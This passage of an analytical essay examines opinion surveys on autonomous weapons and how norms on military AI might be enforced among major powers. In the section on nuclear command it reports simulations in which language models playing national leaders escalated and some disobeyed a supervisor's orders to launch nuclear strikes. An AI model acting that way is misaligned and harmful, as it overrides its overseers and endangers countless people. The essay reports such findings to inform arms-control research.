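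In American polls, the answers depend heavily on the question asked. ARI's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which an advocacy group commissioned a week after the Minab strike, found that 75 per cent of 2,200 adults wanted meaningful human judgement in decisions about lethal force. When asked whether AI weapons should ever be allowed to decide on their own to take a life, 57 per cent said no and 29 per cent said yes. ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), which surveyed 1,976 adults, suggests that the public sympathised with Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon.

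In 2025 Gallup asked Americans about developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons, and found 48 per cent opposed and 39 per cent in favour. Support rose to 53 per cent when respondents were asked to suppose that other countries had developed them first. So about one American in seven supported developing the weapons only if other countries had already done so. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) points out that American defence officials present the race with China in much the same way as Gallup's second question.

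### What changes people's minds

In 2016, Michael Horowitz also found in experiments that Americans became more willing to develop autonomous weapons if other countries or armed groups were doing so, and much more willing to use them if this would protect American troops. He concluded that earlier polls had measured opposition without presenting respondents with such circumstances.

Carpenter objected to this as a way of measuring the public conscience. Horowitz replied in *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) that nearly every survey question frames the issue somehow, including the open-ended ones she preferred. Someone who dislikes all weapons will also oppose autonomous ones, and a simple poll counts that as a view about autonomy. He also defended his scenarios as the kind of argument politicians would really make. That seems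 right to me, but it doesn't answer Carpenter's objection, since people's opposition may still be a matter of conscience even if arguments can weaken it.

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) tested accident risk directly in *Algorithmic Aversion?*. In June 2022 they gave 999 Americans a story about a United Nations force fighting Boko Haram insurgents in Nigeria. Its commander can use either a drone whose pilot picks the target or an autonomous drone, whose program picks it, to attack a training camp in a village. With no further information, only 7 per cent preferred the autonomous drone.

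Other groups read data on how often each drone had mistaken civilians for insurgents in past operations. When the risks were equal, the odds of choosing the autonomous drone doubled. They rose another tenfold when the piloted drone was slightly more likely to hit civilians. Starting from 7 per cent, those ratios imply that roughly 13 per cent chose the autonomous drone when the risks were equal and about 60 per cent when it was slightly safer. Support did not rise significantly further when the autonomous drone was much safer.

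Many respondents evidently assumed the machine would make more mistakes. In a separate sample of 300, people put the risk of hitting the wrong target at about 55 per cent for the autonomous drone and 37 per cent for the piloted one. But error can't be the whole objection, because most people still wanted a human pilot when the risks were equal. By the same rough calculation, about a third wanted one even when the pilot was much more likely to kill civilians. Some of them may not have believed the figures. The rest are the most likely to hold a norm against machines killing, whatever the results.

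The experiment gives less support to two arguments campaigners often use, about accountability and human dignity. Telling people that officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths made no difference to their choice, although 57 per cent of another sample thought legal responsibility was harder to assign with an autonomous drone. In that same sample, 71 per cent saw no difference between the drones in human dignity, but 41 per cent thought it less ethical for a program to do the killing. People seem to object on moral grounds, but not in the terms campaigners use.

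This is somewhat at odds with the 2018 poll, in which 70 per cent of American opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill and only 19 per cent mentioned technical failures. People explain their opposition with a principle, but many give more weight to accuracy when they have to choose between two drones.

### Officers and researchers

Officers' attitudes matter more directly, since they will decide how to use these systems. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the American armed forces draw their generals and admirals (*Trust but verify*, Modern War Institute, 2024). He used a conjoint experiment, which randomly varies several features of an imaginary system to see which affect people's answers. In *Trust but verify*, he reported that the officers doubted the merits of teaming up with machines in a war against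 a comparably strong enemy. In *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), he finds that their trust in AI for strategic decisions depends on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations.

Officers' distrust shows reluctance, but not necessarily disapproval. An officer can distrust a system because it breaks down and gladly accept it once it works. The importance officers place on oversight suggests disapproval more strongly, though they may want oversight because they expect it to make the system more reliable.

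*Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence* surveyed students on Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025. They strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", supervising the system and able to intervene. This is a weaker condition than requiring a human to approve each attack. Military necessity was the main influence on their views, which is unsurprising because Finland was about to leave the Mine Ban Treaty for the same reason. Carpenter found that most American military personnel opposed autonomous weapons, but her survey is now thirteen years old and asked about weapons that few of them had ever seen.

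AI researchers have been more hostile. In 2019 Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The respondents overwhelmingly opposed researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons, but were much less opposed to work on military logistics. Like the public in 2026, they objected to a particular use rather than to all military AI. The survey predates the use of language models in targeting, and the industry has since grown and changed so much that the results are a poor guide to what its staff would refuse to build today. Open letters against these weapons are an even worse guide, because their signatories are self-selected.

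### China and Russia

*Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode and colleagues, 2024) notes that most studies cover a single public, usually a Western one. China is the better documented of the two countries. In the 2018 Ipsos poll, 60 per cent of Chinese respondents opposed autonomous weapons and 32 per cent supported them. In 2026, Chinese respondents gave the highest average ratings for five of the six military uses and agreed least that machines should never decide about life and death.

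In *Mind over Metal*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report similar results from a recent experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. According to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Chinese respondents were more supportive of autonomous weapons overall, but information about the risk of error affected people similarly in all four countries. Whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

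These samples come from online panels, and Ipsos warns that its Chinese respondents are richer and better connected than the general population. People may also be careful about what they tell a pollster where criticising the armed forces can be dangerous. In the 2026 survey, only 6.6 per cent of Chinese respondents said they could not assess any of the six uses, compared with 28.5 per cent in France. The Chinese respondents may have thought more about the subject, or they may have been less willing to admit doubt.

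Ipsos questioned 500 people in Russia in 2018, and there is little other polling on Russian opinion. Fifty-nine per cent opposed autonomous weapons and 18 per cent supported them, and 70 per cent of the opponents said that machines should not be allowed to kill. Those figures resemble Western ones, but they predate the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, in which Russian soldiers have faced Ukrainian drones every day. Neither the nine-country survey nor Ipsos' *New 27-country poll explores opinions for development, use of autonomous weapons systems* (2024) included Russia. No comparable surveys of Chinese or Russian officers, whose views would matter most, seem to be publicly available.

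### What a survey can show about a norm

Survey respondents don't decide whether a weapon is used. They risk nothing by calling it unacceptable, while a commander who gives it up may lose soldiers. As with nuclear weapons, their answers mainly show what reaction a government could expect. Politicians and officers do seem to pay attention to public opinion. Jonathan Chu and Stefano Recchia found in 2022 that seeing poll results changed senior politicians' views on international issues, and Erik Lin-Greenberg found in 2021 that public resistance made officers warier of recommending force.

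Experiments are more informative than polls here because they vary what a person stands to gain. If someone's objection disappears when the weapon becomes more accurate or a rival acquires it, the objection depended on those circumstances. By that test, most Americans do not hold a firm norm against autonomous weapons, though a substantial minority might. Support for human control is wide enough that almost any elected government would be embarrassed to openly announce fully autonomous killing, but it is probably too conditional to stop a government that can say its weapon spares civilians or that the enemy already has it.

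People also have to know about a breach before it can shock them. Bloomberg reported on Maven's part in the Minab strike more than six months later. Surveys before and after such a disclosure would show whether people blame a government more for a death when they learn that software helped choose the victim.

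## How could a norm take hold among major powers, and who would enforce it?

Public disapproval is only one of the things that might keep a government to a norm on military AI. Other states might punish it, and its own ministers and officers might be unwilling to break the norm even in secret. A simple inequality shows how much each of these has to contribute. Restraint holds when

*p* × *s* + *r* > *g*,

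where *g* is the gain from breaking the norm, *p* the chance of being caught, *s* the penalty that others then impose, and *r* the cost that the state charges itself, for example through resignations or its leaders' bad conscience. In the earlier example of a secret nuclear programme, the government lost the benefit if others discovered the programme in time. Here it keeps *g* either way, which suits software that an army has already used in battle before anyone notices.

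The table assumes a gain of 10 and a penalty of 15. These numbers are purely illustrative.

| Chance of being caught (*p*) | Expected penalty (*p* × *s*) | Self-imposed cost (*r*) needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13.5 | None |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | Above 2.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | Above 7 |
| 0.05 | 0.75 | Above 9.25 |

When discovery is nearly certain, outsiders can enforce the norm even if the government has no scruples. At a 20 per cent chance of discovery, most of the restraint has to come from inside the state. Outsiders find it very hard to tell whether a person or a program chose a target, so rules about AI weapons probably belong near the bottom of the table. Weak penalties have the same effect as poor detection. If others could impose a penalty of only 5 on a very powerful state, *r* would have to exceed 5 even if they caught every breach.

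March and Olsen would object to treating a norm as something to weigh against gains. They write that appropriateness "need not attend to consequences". If *r* is weighed this way, a large enough gain will always outweigh it. For example, a government with an *r* of 8 and an expected penalty of 3 breaks the norm once the gain exceeds 11. An officer who has fully internalised the norm never makes this calculation. The inequality therefore describes people who half believe in a norm, or who work with others who do.

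The objection also has a practical side. Under the logic of consequences, one changes a government's behaviour by changing its incentives, whereas under the logic of appropriateness, March and Olsen say, one offers it a different interpretation of itself and its situation. A campaigner might persuade a staff college that a professional officer does not approve targets without reviewing them. But a government can use the same method to escape the norm, by reinterpreting its situation as one of self-defence.

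### Who could punish a major power?

The United States, China and Russia can each veto UN penalties against themselves, so any serious penalty has to come from outside the UN. This veto is an extreme form of the unequal power that Knopf lists among his six obstacles to enforcement.

Allies have some leverage over the United States because it uses their bases and intelligence. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence about suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it thought American strikes on them were illegal. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called the report false, and the strikes continued. If the report was right, a close ally did withhold intelligence over a legal norm, but this was not enough to change American policy. Allies that depend on American protection are unlikely to go much further. Russia depends heavily on trade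 with China, so China could hurt it badly, but has shown no wish to do so over weapons norms.

The United States and China could each use export controls to punish the other for breaching a norm. In October 2022 Washington restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and Japan and the Netherlands later added their own controls. In 2025 China restricted exports of rare earths, which American arms manufacturers need, and Washington eased some of its controls in the talks that followed. But a penalty helps enforce a norm only if it depends on whether a country complies. China would not have regained access to the chips by promising to keep humans in control of its drones, so the American controls may have reduced *g*, by making some weapons harder to build, without adding to *s*.

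Companies also control things that armed forces need. Chesterman (2026) points out in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a few private firms make many of the important decisions about advanced AI, including what to build and when to release it. He adds that states still have formidable powers over those firms, as the Pentagon showed when it excluded Anthropic.

A bad reputation may not deter a dominant state, Patell and Guest (2026) argue in *Demonstrating Restraint*, although imposing this penalty takes no vote or trade embargo. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy, especially if their own country gains. Foreign governments can punish a state in later dealings, but one that expects to become far stronger than everyone else may not care about those. Patell and Guest think a bad reputation would still have some drawbacks, since ruling over resentful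 countries is less attractive than leading willing ones, but they doubt these would be enough to deter such a state.

Governments also apply such penalties unevenly. Chesterman notes that many have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause. Their sympathy is understandable, but other states can use the exception to justify their own actions. After NATO bombed Serbia over Kosovo in 1999, some lawyers defended the campaign as "illegal but legitimate", and Russia later cited such arguments when it annexed Crimea and invaded the rest of Ukraine.

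Retaliation in kind is the penalty a major power has most reason to fear. If China delegates some decision to software, the United States can do the same the next day, without anyone's permission. This gives both a reason to hold back, if each can see what the other is doing. But if the United States does retaliate, both countries will be doing what the norm was meant to prevent.

Dan Hendrycks and colleagues have proposed a harsher version called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states sabotage any rival that tries to dominate the others through AI. States would be punishing a bid for supremacy rather than a breach of the laws of war, and would risk starting the war they wanted to prevent. Patell and Guest note that researchers disagree widely about how likely such preventive attacks are.

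### Starting with nuclear command

A rule that only humans may decide to launch nuclear weapons needs very little enforcement. Leaders don't want to give up that decision, so the gain from breaking the rule, *g*, is small and may be negative. A weak penalty and a little reluctance are then enough to deter violations. Chesterman, reviewing a 2025 book by Maas, mentions nuclear command as an area where a red line on AI seems to be gaining support.

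People who favour the rule can point to a near miss in September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system showed five American missiles approaching. Procedure required Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, to report an attack, but he reported a false alarm. He was right, because the satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missile launches. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) ask whether a military AI system would leave room for that kind of disobedience. They also suggest that each nuclear power may want its enemies to keep humans in control. Even a power that distrusts enemy officers may prefer them to software that might pursue a military objective without human compassion. If so, each power has its own reason to insist that its rivals follow the rule.

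But Petrov judged a warning rather than deciding whether to launch, and the promise that Biden and Xi made in 2024 does not cover warnings. The Pentagon's plan for joining up its command systems, known as JADC2, uses AI to make sense of incoming information and includes nuclear command and communications. An American president could therefore keep the launch decision while software took over the judgement that Petrov made. The narrow rule's main weakness is that it leaves out the uses of AI that the major powers actually want, which is why they find it easy to accept.

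Extending the rule to warnings and advice would be more valuable, but compliance would be much harder to check. Fujimoto and Benz cite simulations in which language models played national leaders. In one, all five models tested escalated, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In another, with twelve models, some disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched nuclear strikes. The models date from about 2023 to early 2025 and the crises were invented, so the results are weak evidence about current models or specialised warning systems. The more lasting problem is that inspectors have no accepted test for whether a model would give reckless advice in a real crisis.

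### A treaty that does not need Russian or American consent

Løvold concludes that with the CCW blocked, supporters of a treaty would have to negotiate elsewhere. Human Rights Watch (2022) had already described two alternatives. A group of willing governments can negotiate independently, as governments did over land mines and cluster munitions, or the UN General Assembly can start the talks, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

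The General Assembly would give the talks wider authority, since every UN member can take part, while the CCW has only 128 parties. Article 36's *Opportunities after the UNGA Resolution on Autonomous Weapons* recommends using Assembly consultations to discuss human rights and ethics, and notes that the CCW's cooperation with campaign groups is under attack. An independent process is easier to keep to its goal, because its organisers can require participants to accept that goal beforehand. Many of the governments that voted for negotiations in October have not backed binding rules, so an Assembly conference would probably include dozens of states that wanted a weak text.

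The UN General Assembly has adopted two treaties that one or a few states had blocked elsewhere. In 1996 India stopped the Conference on Disarmament from adopting a ban on nuclear tests. Australia then took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked a treaty regulating the arms trade, and within days the Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3.

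The test ban is the better precedent for influencing major powers. It has never come into force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it. Yet the United States, China and Russia all went more than twenty-five years after 1996 without openly exploding a nuclear device. That restraint was easier because earthquake sensors around the world can detect a sizeable explosion, so the chance of detection (*p*) was high. All three countries also had data from many earlier tests, so the gain from another test (*g*) was fairly low. A ban on autonomous weapons would have neither advantage.

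The main objection to this route is that the states it is meant to restrain would not join. Supporters can answer that a treaty works partly through the allies of states that stay out. If Germany and other NATO members joined, and then refused to host American autonomous weapons or supply them with targets, the United States would face a significant penalty. But refusing would also endanger these countries' own defence. The cluster munitions treaty let its members fight alongside non-members because NATO governments did not want to choose between the ban and their alliance.

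Timing is another difficulty. The CCW's experts will be working on their text until the end of 2028, and a hesitant government can say it is waiting for them. Human Rights Watch (2022) warned the CCW's members that delay would give developers more time to improve the weapons. Both armies in Ukraine have since begun using some autonomy routinely.

Rewards might bring in more governments. Roberts (2019), in *AI for Peace*, proposes sharing AI for medicine and agriculture with countries that accept limits on its military use. He takes the idea from Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 nuclear assistance programme. That programme helped make inspections possible, although India and Pakistan also used technology from it in their weapons programmes. Such an offer could attract countries with little AI of their own, but it would give China little reason to accept limits, because China already makes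 some of the best AI models.

### Restraint by example

A major power could also limit itself without a treaty and hope that its rivals do the same. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove others from its ships. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar measures eight days later. The two governments withdrew thousands of weapons without inspecting each other. Conditions were unusually good, since the Warsaw Pact had dissolved and both leaders worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the country broke up. In other cases a rival may not reciprocate, even if it signs a treaty. After President Nixon decided in 1969 to give up biological weapons, the Soviet Union signed the treaty that followed but expanded its own programme.

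Patell and Guest examine a more extreme problem, in which other governments fear that American AI will one day let the United States threaten their survival. They might attack first, even if no such advantage is technically possible. The United States would want to convince them that it would leave them alone. But a promise made today is hard to believe because American power might grow enormously, and the gain from breaking the promise would grow with it. The people in charge may also change, or may come to want domination once it is possible.

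An aggressive government has reason to imitate a peaceful one until it is strong enough to attack. Suppose that avoiding a war now is worth 20 to either government, and that the aggressive one also expects to gain 100 from dominating its rivals later. If the peaceful government would accept a cost below 20 to prove its intentions, the aggressive one would accept it too, so rivals would learn nothing from it. Patell and Guest compare four kinds of cost that a government might take on.

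| Kind of cost | When the government pays | Example | Why rivals might doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its word | A public promise | Its voters may forgive a profitable breach |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Research on making AI keep to published limits | An aggressive government would pay it too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continued spending on that research | An aggressive government would pay it too |
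| Reducible cost | Now, with the money back for good conduct | Assets held by a third party | The deposit may be small beside the gain |

The deposit is the most promising of these in principle, because an aggressive government would lose it. In the example, the deposit would have to be worth more than 100, assuming the holder could be sure of keeping it. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States launched an attack. But a country strong enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to take the chips back. Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to agree to such an arrangement today.

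They also consider ways to make domination impossible, such as building AI systems that refuse to help with it. Nobody knows how to make such refusals reliable, and rivals would have to believe that no secret data centre held a system that would help. More modest measures are available now, such as Congress requiring advance notice of covert operations or the Pentagon amending its directive on autonomous weapons. Even a new rule might backfire, since rivals could take it as a sign that the Americans had a new weapon.

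Restraint by example is somewhat more likely to work for ordinary autonomous weapons than in the case Patell and Guest examine. A country that breaks its promise and builds a better drone will still need its neighbours' cooperation. Rivals may also need only partial reassurance, because they are rarely certain that the other side means to attack. But a change of leader could still end the restraint. American policy on land mines has changed with the president several times since 2014, and China has little reason to expect more consistency about drones.

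### Experts on both sides

Haas (1992) argues that when governments don't know what their interests are, they turn to what he calls an epistemic community, a network of professionals with recognised expertise. Its members share values, beliefs about causes and effects, standards for judging evidence, and a policy they want to promote. Their influence grows when officials face technical uncertainty, and lasts if they gain positions inside ministries and international organisations.

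Nuclear arms control is the classic example of a norm taking hold among major powers. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, traces the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 to ideas that American scientists and strategists had developed over the previous two decades. They argued that missile defences, which seem purely protective, could put both sides in more danger. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first. But a side with good defences may hope to strike first and stop the weakened reply, so the other side builds more missiles or prepares to fire them sooner.

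Some of these experts had changed their minds. Jerome Wiesner, who later advised President Kennedy, had been staff director of a government study of how to survive a nuclear war, which convinced him that no defence could really protect the American people. Most American generals found the new theories odd, and Soviet leaders did too. In 1967 Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument when American officials put it to him. Five years later his government accepted strict limits on missile defences. Adler argues that the Americans' ideas had spread to the Soviet Union in the meantime. Scientists from both blocs had been meeting since 1957 at the Pugwash conferences, among other places.

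Adler's history shows how a norm can reach a rival government without coercion, but the two governments also had practical reasons to limit missile defences, which were very expensive and did not work well. The United States left the treaty in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller states and Russia was too weak to punish it for leaving. Haas acknowledges that the influence of experts still depends on the distribution of power, and one study in his collection found that they could agree only on matters "removed from the political whirl". *Hard Problems, Soft Answers* studies the American and Russian scientists who supported joint nuclear programmes in the 1990s, many of which eventually faltered.

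Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to take on a similar role. They work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but write in their own name. They argue that diplomats cannot write enforceable rules until someone defines the dangerous abilities and finds ways to measure them. They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that let inspectors tell them apart by the neutrons from their warheads.

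One proposal for AI is to monitor the computing power that armed forces use, on the hypothesis that computing power is closely related to risk in military systems. Its proponents have not tested this hypothesis, and the small models in Ukrainian drones suggest that it fails for some of the weapons that matter most. Monitoring may work better for large planning systems.

AI researchers also fit Haas's definition less well than the nuclear strategists did. Many have opposed lethal autonomous weapons, so they may share some values. But they disagree about which systems are dangerous and why, and Fujimoto and Benz concede that no method of examining a model yet gives evidence that all experts would accept. Complete agreement may not be necessary, since Adler describes the arms controllers as several factions with some common ground. Chinese and Russian researchers would also have to hold similar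 views and have their leaders' attention, which is a harder condition to meet.

### After a disaster

Chesterman believes that major changes to global institutions come only after a crisis. The First World War led to the League of Nations and the Second to the United Nations, and he traces the IAEA to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A disaster could raise *r*, because officials would know what they were risking, and *s*, because other governments would be angrier.

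The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the most encouraging example for relations between major powers. It frightened both leaders without killing large numbers of people. Within a year the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. They had been discussing a test ban since the 1950s, so they had something ready to agree on.

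Other shocks worked slowly or badly. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima, and the NPT came another eleven years later. In 1946 an American committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed putting nuclear weapons under international control. The plan failed, as Roberts recalls, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. Soviet leaders had immediately concluded from Hiroshima that they needed a bomb too. If autonomous weapons had a spectacular success, other armies might likewise decide that they needed them, however many people had been killed.

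People also have to agree about what caused the disaster. After the Minab strike, officials gave conflicting accounts of Maven's part in it, so governments that oppose new rules can blame old maps or careless officers. Nine months later, CCW members still could not agree to negotiate a treaty. Most future accidents will probably be just as hard to explain.

An accident between major powers would be clearer but far more dangerous. Fujimoto and Benz cite researcher Chris Meserole's warning that a rival might mistake an AI failure for an attack. Governments usually settle such misunderstandings by showing each other evidence. If engineers cannot explain why their system fired, or promise that it won't happen again, the rival has little reason to believe it was an accident. Nobody can responsibly rely on such an accident to build a norm, but governments can have a text, a hotline and some trusted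 experts ready in case one happens, as Kennedy and Khrushchev partly did.

### The argument that restraint is futile or harmful

Sceptics doubt that any of these routes is worth trying. Fujimoto and Benz summarise three of their arguments. Angelo Codevilla considers arms control futile because agreements do not change the interests that set countries against each other. Julian Schofield argues that successful arms control can make war more likely by weakening the balance of power that had held an aggressor back. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman stress that the openness needed to prove compliance can also show an enemy where to attack.

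The inequality shows the harm to a state that keeps a norm when its rivals do not. Once a rival has autonomous drones, an army that copies it gains a new capability and avoids defeat, so *g* might rise from 10 to 25. Other governments are also likely to excuse it, which might reduce *s* from 15 to 5. Even with a 90 per cent chance of discovery, the expected penalty is then only 4.5, and *r* would have to exceed 20.5 for the state to keep the norm. Finland and its neighbours faced a similar choice when they left the land mine treaty, and few people would say their governments had a duty to accept a higher risk of conquest.

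Fujimoto and Benz reply that the obstacles to arms control make the dangers of military AI more urgent. That doesn't answer Codevilla, since an urgent problem may still have no solution. They make a stronger argument when they cite Thomas Schelling, an economist who helped found the theory of arms control. Schelling argued that enemies with conflicting interests can still gain together, because both lose from a war neither wanted. The Soviet Union and the United States were still enemies when they signed the ABM Treaty, and both stayed in it for the rest of the Cold War.

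One-sided restraint does not always harm the state that practises it. Soviet cheating on biological weapons did not lead to an American defeat, and the United States had given up little because it had nuclear weapons to deter a biological attack. A country that kept humans in charge of launching its nuclear weapons would also give up little, even if a rival did not do the same. But restraint would probably harm an infantry brigade whose piloted drones the enemy could jam.

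Schofield's warning applies mainly to limits that weaken a defender more than an attacker, so negotiators would have to ask who depends most on the weapon. The problem that Coe and Vaynman describe affects any rule that needs inspectors, because an inspector who learns how a drone recognises a tank also learns how to disguise a tank from it. A rule about conduct avoids this problem, but it is easier to break without being detected.

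Governments can reduce the risk of being the only side to hold back by promising only not to go first. Many did this in 1925, when they gave up gas but kept the right to reply in kind. A similar promise not to be the first to use drones that hunt people without a pilot would leave an army free to respond if its enemy broke the rule. Soldiers could recognise a gas attack, but if neither side can prove whether a drone had a pilot, each can claim that the other went first.
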